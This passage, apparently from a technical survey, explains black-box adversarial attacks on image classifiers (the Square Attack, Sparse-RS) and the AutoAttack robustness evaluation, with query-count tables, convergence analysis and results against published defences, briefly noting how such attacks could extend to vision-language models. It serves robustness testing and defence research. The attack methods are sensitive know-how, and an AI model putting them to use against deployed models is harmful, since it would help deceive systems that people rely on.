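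Squares have a much smaller advantage over rectangles, with a mean of 73 queries against 93. This fits the count of patches, since a rectangle that isn't too narrow covers nearly as many patches as a square. Replacing the striped start with independent random signs had about as large an effect, raising the mean to 91.

The ablation is better evidence for the design than the argument about filters is, but it covers only one network and one distance limit. It also compares squares only with rectangles and scattered pixels, so it doesn't show that squares are the best shape. Yatsura and colleagues list other shapes and learned positions among the things still to try.

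### The convergence result and its gap

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that random search converges under certain conditions. If $g$ is the loss and $\delta$ is the random change at some step, the proof needs the changes to average zero, not to be too long, and to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\langle \delta, v \rangle| \geq \tilde{C}\,\gamma_t\,\|v\|_2 \quad \text{for every direction } v$$

Here $\langle \delta, v \rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, $\gamma_t$ is the step size and $\tilde{C}$ is a positive constant. The condition requires a random change to move along or against the gradient by some minimum amount on average, whatever the gradient's direction. The attack keeps a change that moves against the gradient, because the loss falls, and discards one that moves along it.

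On average, each query then lowers the loss by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\tilde{C}\,\gamma_t\,\|\nabla g\|_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,C H \gamma_t^2$$

where $C$ limits the length of the changes and $H$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss varies from place to place. The first term is the gain from following the slope, and the second is the most that curvature can take away. As long as the gradient is large and the steps are small, the loss keeps falling. Since it can't fall forever, the gradient must eventually become small. With $T$ queries and steps of size $\gamma/\sqrt{T}$, the smallest expected gradient along the way is at most

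$$\frac{2}{\gamma\,\tilde{C}\sqrt{T}}\left(g(x_0) - \mathbb{E}\,g(x_{T+1}) + \frac{\gamma^2 C H}{2}\right)$$

If the total fall in the loss stays the same, four times as many queries halve this bound.

The squares that the attack draws don't satisfy the condition. Suppose the gradient $v$ is a checkerboard, with +1 and −1 on alternate pixels. A square with an even side contains equal numbers of each, so changing all its pixels by the same amount always makes $\langle \delta, v \rangle$ zero, even though $v$ is nonzero. Real gradients are unlikely to be perfect checkerboards, but the proof needs the condition to hold for every direction.

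Squares with independent signs do satisfy the condition. In a 2 by 2 square on the same checkerboard, $|\langle \delta, v \rangle|$ averages $3\varepsilon$ when the four changes of $\pm 2\varepsilon$ are independent. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved the condition for this version, which needed 153 queries on average in the ablation. Their proof therefore covers a version that takes about twice as many queries as the one people use.

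Some of the other conditions don't match the attack either:

- The proof assumes that the search can go anywhere, while the attack has to stay within $\varepsilon$ of the original image.
- It assumes that the slope of the loss changes smoothly. This excludes networks built from ReLU units, such as ResNet-50, because a ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1.
- It makes the gradient as small as desired only by taking ever smaller steps. The attack's smallest possible change is a single pixel, which still moves by $2\varepsilon$ in each channel.

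Even where the proof applies, it guarantees only that the search gets close to a point where the loss is nearly flat. Such a point can still have a positive margin, in which case the model classifies it correctly. The proof gives a reason to expect steady progress from this kind of search, but it doesn't guarantee an adversarial example.

### Sparse-RS: few pixels and patches

Random search needs only a way to draw candidates that meet the constraints, so it can handle constraints that are awkward for gradient methods. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used it in *Sparse-RS* for perturbations that may change only a small part of the image, but by any amount.

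The $L_0$ version starts by picking $k$ random pixels and setting each of their colour channels to 0 or 1. At every step, it returns some of these pixels to their original values, picks the same number of new ones and gives them random colours. It keeps the swap if the margin falls. The share of pixels it swaps shrinks over time, as the squares do. With $k = 50$ and a share of 0.2, for example, it swaps 10 pixels in one step.

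Croce and colleagues tested it on 500 ImageNet images, changing at most 50 of the 50,176 pixels in each. The table shows the share of images that each network got wrong after the attack, including any that it had already mislabelled.

| Attack | Access | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adapted to $L_0$ | White-box | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| The same, with estimated gradients | Score-based | 61.4% | 51.8% |
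| Sparse-RS, 10,000 queries | Score-based | 98.2% | 95.8% |

Sparse-RS did better than an attack with full access to the network. Gradients are of little help in choosing which pixels to change, which is why C&W's $L_0$ attack has to freeze pixels one at a time. Sparse-RS also beat FMN and six other white-box attacks under a slightly different limit, on the number of changed colour values. The comparison didn't include σ-zero, a stronger white-box $L_0$ attack that appeared later.

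A calculation for a simple case suggests how random search can succeed with fewer queries than there are pixel values. Take a linear classifier with $d$ inputs, each either 0 or 1, and an attacker who may flip $k$ of them. Finding the best $k$ by measuring every input separately takes about $d$ queries. If the attacker is content with any $k$ of the best $m$, and swaps one input at a time, the expected number of queries is less than

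$$(d-k)\,k\,\frac{\ln k + 2}{m-k}$$

A 224×224 colour image has $d$ = 150,528 inputs. Finding $k = 50$ inputs among the best 10% takes fewer than 3,000 queries on average. Random search saves queries by looking for a good set of inputs instead of the best one. Whether a good set is enough depends on how close the image is to the boundary.

Sparse-RS also produces adversarial patches, small areas that the attacker may fill with any colours. Each query tests either a new position for the patch or new colours in square areas within it. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels and 10,000 queries, it fooled VGG-16 on 87.8% of images and ResNet-50 on 79.5%. A version that used the ordinary Square Attack to fill the patch did nearly as well, at 85.6% and 78.5%.

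A white-box patch attack still did better, with success rates of 98.3% and 82.2%. Its lead was much larger for targeted attacks with patches of 40 by 40 pixels, where it succeeded on 99.4% and 94.8% of images. Sparse-RS succeeded on 72.7% and 55.6%, even with 50,000 queries. The colours inside a patch can vary continuously, so gradients are more useful there than for choosing individual pixels.

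## How many queries the Square Attack needs

On an ordinary ImageNet classifier with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05, the Square Attack typically finds an adversarial example within about 25 queries. It typically needs thousands when the attacker chooses the target class. Published averages can mislead because most leave out the images on which an attack failed.

### The original comparison

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on three normally trained networks, using 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. Each attack could use up to 10,000 queries per image and had to stay within an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.05 or an $L_2$ distance of 5. Each cell gives the failure rate and the mean and median number of queries. The query figures cover only successful attacks on images the network originally labelled correctly.

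| Limit | Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | Square | 0.3%, 197, 24 | 0.0%, 73, 11 | 0.0%, 31, 1 |
| $L_\infty$ | SignHunter | 1.0%, 471, 95 | 0.1%, 129, 39 | 0.3%, 95, 43 |
| $L_\infty$ | Bandits | 3.4%, 957, 218 | 1.4%, 727, 136 | 2.0%, 394, 36 |
| $L_2$ | Square | 7.1%, 1,100, 385 | 0.7%, 616, 170 | 0.8%, 377, 109 |
| $L_2$ | SimBA | 35.5%, 651, 564 | 12.7%, 582, 467 | 7.9%, 452, 360 |
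| $L_2$ | Bandits | 9.8%, 1,486, 660 | 6.8%, 939, 392 | 10.2%, 511, 196 |

The Square Attack had the lowest failure rate in every column. For $L_\infty$, SignHunter needed 1.8 to 3 times as many queries on average. The median of 1 on VGG-16 means that at least half of the attacks succeeded with the starting stripes, before the search had added any squares. An evolutionary search by Laurent Meunier and colleagues had a slightly lower median on Inception v3, 20 queries against 24, but it averaged 424 queries and failed on 2.3% of the images.

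The researchers who ran this comparison also invented the winning attack, so their treatment of the rival attacks matters. They used the settings that the rivals' creators recommended, and they fixed a bug in the Bandits code, which had selected the images to attack without rescaling them as the networks expected. On VGG-16, Bandits' failure rate was 8.4% in its original paper and 2.0% after the fix.

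The random seed has little effect on the results. Over ten runs on ResNet-50 with different seeds, the mean number of queries was 72 for $L_\infty$, with a standard deviation of 2, and 638 for $L_2$, with a standard deviation of 12. The size of the first square matters more. When that square covered between 1.25% and 40% of the image, the $L_\infty$ mean stayed below 140 and the median below 20. SignHunter's mean on the same network was 129, so with a badly chosen size the Square Attack could need more queries than SignHunter on average, though its median would still be lower.

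### Averages that leave out the failures

SimBA's lower mean query count in the $L_2$ attacks on Inception v3 (651, against 1,100 for the Square Attack) is partly due to the images it failed on. It failed on more than a third of them, and those don't count towards its mean. The Square Attack solved many of these images but needed many queries to do so, which raised its mean.

SimBA's design also keeps its mean query count low. With steps of 0.2, for example, its perturbation reaches the limit of 5 after 625 accepted steps, or roughly 900 queries, so no successful attack can take much longer than that.

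Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore recalculated the figures for the images on which the Square Attack, SimBA and Bandits all succeeded. The table gives the mean, with the median in brackets.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 352 (181) | 287 (116) | 217 (80) |
| SimBA | 647 (552) | 563 (446) | 421 (332) |

SimBA's figures hardly change, but the Square Attack's mean on Inception v3 falls by two-thirds. If Bandits succeeded on nearly all the images that SimBA did, the Square Attack must have averaged about 2,800 queries on the rest of its successes.

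Comparing attacks only on images that they all solve also has a drawback. It leaves out every image that the weakest attack can't solve, so it doesn't show which attack is best on hard images. Plotting the share of all images solved against the number of queries avoids both problems. On such a plot for Inception v3, the Square Attack's $L_\infty$ success rate was more than 10% higher than any other plotted attack's between 100 and 1,000 queries.

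Easy images also distort the average query count. In *SoK*, a survey and re-evaluation of black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) found that the Square Attack's first query alone fooled Inception v3 on about 35% of images. These successes lower the average but don't reflect the quality of the search, because the attack had not yet received any feedback. Suya and colleagues recommend testing attacks on harder tasks, because nearly every method succeeds at untargeted attacks on undefended networks.

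At the other extreme, some images resist every attack. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared 59 black-box attacks in *BlackboxBench* and found that these images tend to lie far from the decision boundary. Query counts therefore vary widely from image to image, but averages over large samples are stable. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same across five random samples of 1,000 images, each with one image from every ImageNet class. A sample of that size is large enough to compare attacks, provided that it covers all the classes.

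### Smaller limits and chosen targets

An $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05 lets each value change by almost 13 brightness levels out of 255, a change people can see. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested a limit of 4/255, at which the changes were imperceptible.

| Network | Mean at 0.05 | Mean at 4/255 | Median at 4/255 | Failures at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 31 | 424 | 115 | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 73 | 652 | 213 | 0.3% |
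| Inception v3 | 197 | 1,013 | 391 | 5.4% |

Reducing the limit on the perturbation to less than a third of its original value multiplied the mean number of queries by 5 to 14. At 1/255, the smallest limit that Zheng and colleagues tried, the Square Attack succeeded on only 31% of images, and no other score-based attack they tested did better.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, describes the Square Attack as requiring only a few dozen queries. That is accurate for a typical image when the limit on the perturbation is 0.05, but not when the limit is small enough to hide the change.

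Targeted attacks need even more queries. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) points out that in an untargeted attack, the margin implicitly leads the search towards the nearest boundary. A targeted attack may have to reach a distant one. The table shows Andriushchenko and colleagues' results on Inception v3 with random targets. They allowed 100,000 queries per image for $L_\infty$ and 60,000 for $L_2$.

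| Limit | Attack | Failures | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, 0.05 | Square | 0.0% | 4,584 | 2,859 |
| $L_\infty$, 0.05 | Evolutionary search | 0.0% | 6,662 | 4,692 |
| $L_\infty$, 0.05 | Parsimonious | 0.0% | 7,184 | 5,116 |
| $L_\infty$, 0.05 | SignHunter | 1.1% | 8,814 | 5,481 |
| $L_\infty$, 0.05 | Bandits | 7.5% | 25,341 | 18,053 |
| $L_2$, 5 | Square | 33.5% | 19,794 | 15,946 |
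| $L_2$, 5 | SimBA | 25.5% | 30,576 | 30,180 |
| $L_2$, 5 | Bandits | 24.5% | 20,489 | 17,122 |

For $L_\infty$, the targeted Square Attack needed 23 times as many queries on average as the untargeted version, which had a mean of 197. It still needed the fewest queries of the methods compared and never failed. Two of the closest competing methods also succeeded on every image, so leaving out failures doesn't affect their means.

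For $L_2$, the Square Attack failed more often than either attack it was compared with, so averaging only over successful attacks now favors it. If every failed attack used all 60,000 queries, the average per attacked image would be about 33,300 for the Square Attack and 30,200 for Bandits, which reverses their order. The test used only 200 images, and the Square Attack failed on 18 more of them than Bandits did.

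*RobustBlack* (2024), which tests black-box attacks on defended models, warns that random search may be less efficient than methods that follow gradients for targeted attacks. The $L_2$ results are consistent with this warning, but the $L_\infty$ results are not.

### Comparing the cost with C&W

C&W needs only computing time, while the Square Attack's user may have to pay for each query. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per query, the average untargeted $L_\infty$ attack on Inception v3 would cost 20 cents and the average targeted one $4.58. The attack needs very little computation on the user's own computer, since drawing a square is simple.

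The two attacks are easier to compare when both run on the same computer, as they do when researchers test their own model. Each Square Attack query is one forward pass through the network. Each C&W step also needs a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. One common library runs 5,000 C&W steps by default, which takes about as much computation as 15,000 Square Attack queries. The Square Attack stops after at most 10,000 queries, and usually long before that.

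But C&W uses that computation to solve a harder problem, finding the smallest perturbation. On Inception v3, it never failed, and its mean $L_2$ distance for the easiest target was 0.32. The Square Attack failed on 7.1% of images for the same network, although its $L_2$ limit of 5 allowed perturbations more than 15 times as long. The two experiments used different images. The Square Attack needs less computation, but that is little help to a tester who has the weights and wants to find the smallest $L_2$ change that causes an error.

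ZOO, the score-based version of C&W, was allowed up to 384,000 queries per image on ImageNet. The Square Attack needed far fewer, 1,100 on average, partly because its distance limit was about four times the length of ZOO's average perturbation.

Comparisons with ZOO also depend on whether they count iterations or queries, because one iteration of an attack may take several queries, as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes. A chart of success against iterations would understate the number of queries ZOO needs by a factor of 256.

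Query-based attacks can also differ in how much computing time the attacker needs. Suya and colleagues compared the Square Attack with an attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the scores to choose each query carefully. This takes a lot of local computation, which grows with the number of queries. The Square Attack succeeded on more images for the same number of queries and for the same running time, even though the Bayesian attack is designed to save queries. Suya and colleagues recommend that researchers report both query count and running time.

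### Attacks that need fewer queries

Several newer attacks need fewer queries than the Square Attack, and the clearest examples use a substitute model. Zheng and colleagues ran 16 score-based attacks in the same code base. The Square Attack was the best random-search attack, and SignHunter was the best of those that estimate gradients from queries alone. Both did worse than MCG and PRGF, which use substitutes as well as queries. PRGF uses a substitute's gradient to guide its estimate of the target's gradient, and MCG uses what it has learned from other images and models. BASES and CG-Attack, which also use substitutes, reached high success rates with fewer queries than the Square Attack.

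According to Zheng and colleagues, most score-based attacks before 2022 improved either the success rate or the number of queries, and only combining them with substitutes improved both. Their ranking is not fully independent, since one of them, Baoyuan Wu, also helped develop CG-Attack. They also overstate the lead slightly when they write that the four attacks with substitutes did better at every perturbation limit. At 1/255, the Square Attack tied MCG for the highest success rate, 31%.

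Suya and colleagues showed that the Square Attack can benefit from substitutes too. ODS-RGF, an attack that takes its search directions from substitutes, had beaten the Square Attack in tests by ODS-RGF's creators, but the Square Attack had no substitutes in those tests. Suya's group gave it the same four substitute networks in the simplest way they could. They made adversarial examples on the substitutes, tried them on the target, and then ran the Square Attack only on the images for which this had failed.

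| Attack | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square, no substitutes | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square after a transfer attempt | 100% | 117 |

The combined attack needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. The saving probably comes from images that never reach the Square Attack's search, rather than from a faster search. If the search took its usual 2,317 queries per image, an average of 117 across all images would mean that only about 5% of them reached it.

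Whether these lower counts matter depends on how easily an attacker can get a good substitute model. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that the counts leave out what it takes to train one. This objection is weak for everyday photographs, because trained networks are freely available, but Suya and colleagues caution that such networks may not exist in other fields, particularly those where security is critical. They consider the most realistic case to be an attacker who has plenty of training data from a somewhat different source than the target's, but they found few published attacks that assume this.

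*TransferBench* evaluates attacks that combine several substitutes. It covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with different pairings of substitutes and targets and some robust targets. Existing methods did not carry over well to the harder settings, and using queries to refine the transferred examples brought little or no benefit. These findings are compatible with the result for the combined Square Attack, which runs a full search on the target after the transfer fails. But they suggest that transfer could solve a much smaller share of images, and so save far fewer queries, when the substitutes differ more from the target.

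Some recent score-based attacks solve different problems, so their query counts shouldn't be ranked together. *GSBA$^K$* (2025) attacks a classifier's $K$ highest-ranked predictions rather than only the top one. BruSLeAttack (2024) limits the number of changed pixels, and *Random Logit Scaling* calls it the state of the art for such sparse changes. *Opportunistic Target Selection* changes how an attack uses its queries by choosing the target class during the attack, whereas earlier targeted attacks fix it in advance.

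The Square Attack is still a standard point of comparison for untargeted $L_\infty$ attacks that don't use a substitute model. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes it as having strong query efficiency in practice, but this is a description of earlier work. The broadest direct comparison is still BlackboxBench, which covers attacks published up to 2023.

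### Transformers and other architectures

The argument for square-shaped changes is that convolutional filters process small, compact patches of an image. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore tested the attack on three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels to cover a wider area. At an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05, the attack succeeded on every image, and the mean number of queries for the three networks was 48, 57 and 86, about the same as for VGG-16 and ResNet-50. However, the dilated networks use dilation only in their later layers, so their first layers still process compact patches.

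Vision transformers differ more from standard convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 cuts the image into separate blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and relates all the blocks to one another, without sliding a filter across the image. Zheng and colleagues tested five ImageNet networks, including ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network whose design borrows from transformers. They measured how hard each network was to attack by dividing the mean number of queries by the success rate. For example, an attack that averages 200 queries and succeeds on 80% of images scores 250.

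For most attacks, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T had higher scores than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, meaning that they took more queries to fool, withstood the attack more often, or both. Inception v3 was sometimes just as hard to fool, for instance with Bandits and the Parsimonious attack. ConvNeXt-T is a modern convolutional network and did about as well as ViT-B/16, a transformer, so the extra resistance can't come simply from lacking sliding filters.

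Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference between networks to the shape of their decision boundaries. They plotted each network's predictions on a flat slice through three random images. The slices for ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were broken up into many small regions, so an image often had several wrong classes close by. The networks that were harder to attack had larger, more continuous regions. This explanation is plausible, but a few two-dimensional slices are weak evidence about a space with more than 100,000 dimensions. The networks also differ in both training and architecture, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

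Neither BlackboxBench nor the experiments by Suya and colleagues include vision-language models, which process images and text together. The Square Attack can run unchanged on a model that scores an image against a fixed list of captions, because those scores work like class scores. A model that answers questions about an image in free text has no fixed list of classes, so the attacker would first have to define a score to lower. Query counts from ImageNet classifiers are a poor guide to how many queries such an attack would need.

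## The Square Attack and AutoAttack as tests of robustness claims

The Square Attack is most useful for testing a defence when it finds errors that gradient attacks miss. A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so the best white-box attack must do at least as well as the best black-box one. If PGD leaves a model with 80% robust accuracy and the Square Attack leaves it with 20% under the same perturbation limit, the model's true robust accuracy is at most 20%, and PGD missed adversarial examples. The usual cause is gradient masking, although too few steps or a badly chosen step size can have the same effect.

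A model may still mask its gradients even if the Square Attack does worse than PGD, because both attacks may miss adversarial examples that a better one would find. Masked gradients can also defeat black-box attacks that estimate gradients, such as ZOO. The Square Attack compares scores after changes of up to $2\varepsilon$ per value, so it can make progress as long as changes of that size move the margin.

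### Defences on which PGD failed

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained against $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3. They limited the $L_2$ size of the changes instead, a setting where earlier work had found that gradient masking defeats PGD. The table shows the network's robust accuracy under each attack. The black-box attacks could make up to 10,000 queries per image.

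| Attack | $L_2$ limit 2.0 | $L_2$ limit 2.5 | $L_2$ limit 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 random start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 random starts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 random starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a limit of 2.5, PGD with 100 starts left accuracy at 36.0%, which could pass for moderate robustness, but a single run of the Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. The gap is far too large for chance to explain, since ten repeats of the Square Attack at a limit of 2.0 had a standard deviation of only 1.4 points.

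The PGD rows already show that the search was far from converging at 2.5, where each tenfold increase in starts removed another 15 to 18 points. Under the $L_\infty$ limit that the network was trained for, going from 1 start to 20 removed less than 3 points.

SignHunter did worst, even though it is also a black-box attack. Its $L_2$ version changes every pixel by the same amount, $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$ for an image of $d$ values. On MNIST, with a limit of 2.5, that is 2.5/28, or about 0.09. The network had learned to withstand changes of 0.3 to every pixel, so SignHunter was trying the kind of perturbation that the network resisted best. An attack that avoids gradients can therefore still fail to expose a masked model if it only tries perturbations that the model can handle.

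#### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

Two defences from 2018 add a penalty during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of randomly paired images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Marius Mosbach and colleagues had already broken both with PGD, but they needed up to 10,000 random starts per image. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the Square Attack once on the same models, with up to 20,000 queries. The table shows robust accuracy at an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. "Many starts" means 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

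| Defence and images | PGD, 1 start | PGD, many starts | Bandits | SignHunter | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| Pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

PGD with many starts still did slightly better on three of the four models, so the Square Attack's advantage here is that it needs less computation. Even at two steps per start, 10,000 starts would take as many forward passes as the Square Attack's whole query limit, plus the backward passes. An evaluator who ran PGD once would have measured 70.6% robust accuracy for logit squeezing on MNIST, and one run of the Square Attack would have shown that this figure was too high.

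#### Post-averaging

The post-averaging defence classifies an image by averaging the network's outputs over random points on several spheres around it. Its creators measured its robustness with PGD. At an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, PGD left 88.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on ImageNet, while the Square Attack left 15.8% and 0.4%. The ImageNet figure should have looked suspicious even without a second attack, because the defended model's accuracy on unaltered images was 77.3%, and PGD had lowered it by only 1.2 percentage points.

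#### Networks whose robustness holds up

The Square Attack can also beat gradient attacks on defences that work. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it with 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each on two adversarially trained MNIST networks that many researchers had already attacked at an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3. It reduced the accuracy of the network from Mądry and colleagues to 88.25%, slightly short of the best white-box result of 88.13%. On the network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, it reduced accuracy to 92.58%, beating the best white-box result of 93.33%.

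The TRADES result shows that the white-box attacks had missed adversarial examples for at least 75 of the 10,000 test images, but this lowers the network's robust accuracy by less than one point and barely weakens the robustness claim. A small lead for the Square Attack over the white-box attacks is a reason to test the defence with stronger attacks, while a lead of 30 or 70 points refutes the original claim.

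### The four attacks in AutoAttack

The cases above suggest running gradient attacks and the Square Attack together. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, turned this into a fixed procedure called AutoAttack. They blamed many inflated claims on badly tuned attacks, and found that even papers trying to follow Carlini and colleagues' 2019 evaluation guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. AutoAttack therefore leaves the evaluator nothing to tune:

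| Attack | Goal | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong class | 1 run of 100 steps |
| APGD with the DLR loss | Each of 9 chosen classes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| FAB | Each of 9 chosen classes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Any wrong class | 1 run of up to 5,000 queries |

The nine classes are the wrong ones with the highest scores on the original image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet. Targeting several classes in turn usually works better than an untargeted attack, which accepts any error. On one CIFAR-10 defence, APGD with the DLR loss reduced accuracy to 48.96% with five untargeted attempts and to 37.29% when it targeted the nine classes separately.

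If every attack fails on an image, the two versions of APGD together use 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, while the Square Attack uses 5,000 forward passes. If a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, the Square Attack takes more compute than the two versions of APGD combined.

#### APGD: a step size that adjusts itself

PGD's results depend heavily on its step size, and the best value differs from model to model. With a fixed step, the loss also tends to level off early, so running PGD for longer adds little. APGD (Auto-PGD) starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, enough to cross the whole permitted range, and halves them when progress slows. It also carries over part of the previous movement:

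$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \eta \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^k))\right)$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $L$ is the loss the attack raises, and $\Pi$ moves the image back inside the limit. The first line is an ordinary PGD step, and the second mixes it with the previous step.

In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these holds:

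- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- It kept the step size at the last check, and the highest loss so far hasn't risen since.

Between steps 22 and 41, for example, at least 15 of the 19 steps must raise the loss, or the first rule halves the step size. After halving it, APGD continues from the image with the highest loss it has found. The Square Attack shrinks its squares for a similar reason, but at fixed points regardless of progress.

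Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for $L_\infty$ robustness, giving each attack 100 steps and five restarts. The table shows mean robust accuracy under APGD and under the version of PGD that most often did best.

| Loss | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| C&W's difference of logits | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

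Replacing cross-entropy with a loss based on logits gained more than four points, while the automatic step size gained one or two. The automatic step size still matters for reliability, because an evaluator doesn't know in advance which fixed value will suit a new defence. APGD did worse than PGD mainly on models that obscure their gradients. On those models, PGD worked best when its steps were as large as $2\varepsilon$, which Croce and Hein compare to an informed random search.

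#### The DLR loss: a rescaled margin

Cross-entropy can fail because of how its gradient depends on the probabilities. If $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$ and $y$ is the correct class, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left(\nabla_x Z_i - \nabla_x Z_y\right)$$

When the network is so confident that the probabilities of all the wrong classes round to 0, every term in the cross-entropy gradient becomes 0 and PGD has no direction to follow. Defensive distillation had this effect, and other defences can too. On one CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images, APGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only to 79.67%, while AutoAttack's four attacks together lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing that model's logits by a constant made PGD with cross-entropy far more effective.

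C&W's difference of logits avoids the vanishing probabilities, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divided it by another difference of logits. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

where $Z_{(1)}$ is the highest logit and $Z_{(3)}$ the third highest. The numerator is the margin. For a correctly classified image the loss lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive once the network makes an error.

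If the logits are 4, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the margin is 1 and the DLR loss is −1/3. Multiplying all the logits by 100 raises the margin to 100, but the loss is still −100/300 = −1/3. Adding 10 to every logit doesn't change the loss either.

In exact arithmetic, though, this invariance can't explain why DLR did better than the plain difference of logits. APGD uses only the sign of the gradient for $L_\infty$ limits and only its direction for $L_2$ limits, and scaling all the logits equally changes neither, so the denominator must help in another way. It favours images on which the runner-up nearly ties with the correct class and the third class is well behind. For example, lowering the third logit from 1 to 0 improves the loss from −0.33 to −0.25 without changing the margin.

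Across the 43 models, the plain difference was as much as 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. For $L_2$ limits, the choice of loss mattered little.

The targeted version needs a different denominator:

$$\text{DLR}_t(x, y) = -\frac{Z_y - Z_t}{Z_{(1)} - \left(Z_{(3)} + Z_{(4)}\right)/2}$$

If the target $t$ has the third-highest logit and the attack used the original denominator, the numerator and denominator would be equal, so the loss would stay at −1 and provide no gradient. With logits of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the new denominator gives a loss of −3/3.5 ≈ −0.86, which can rise as the target's logit approaches the highest.

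#### Taking the worst case for each image

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it, as Athalye and colleagues had recommended. The attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that every earlier attack failed on. The Square Attack runs last, so on an undefended model there may be no images left for it to attack.

Averaging over the attacks instead can hide a complete failure. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the four attacks left accuracies of 89.48%, 0%, 0% and 35.82%. The average is 31.3%, even though two of the attacks made the network misclassify every image. Carlini had criticised an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for reporting such averages.

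### What AutoAttack found in published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, it was 0.03 points higher than the original figure, which came from a PGD attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

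APGD with the DLR loss, on its own, lowered accuracy below the reported figure on 45 of the 49 models, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for APGD with cross-entropy and 17 for the Square Attack. Those 17 include all nine MNIST models. The table shows the accuracy remaining after each attack on six models for which the results differed widely. The $L_\infty$ limits are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.02 for the diverse ensemble and about 8/255 for the other CIFAR-10 models.

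| Defence and images | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| New training loss, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Diverse ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 30.4% | 0.18% | 0.01% | 0.06% | 88.55% | 0.00% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
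| Adversarial training, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Training for provable robustness, MNIST | 96.38% | 95.32% | 94.88% | 96.84% | 93.97% | 93.96% |

The first row is typical of ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The gradient attacks give nearly the same robust accuracy, but accuracy under the Square Attack is about 9 points higher, so using the Square Attack alone would considerably overstate such a model's robustness.

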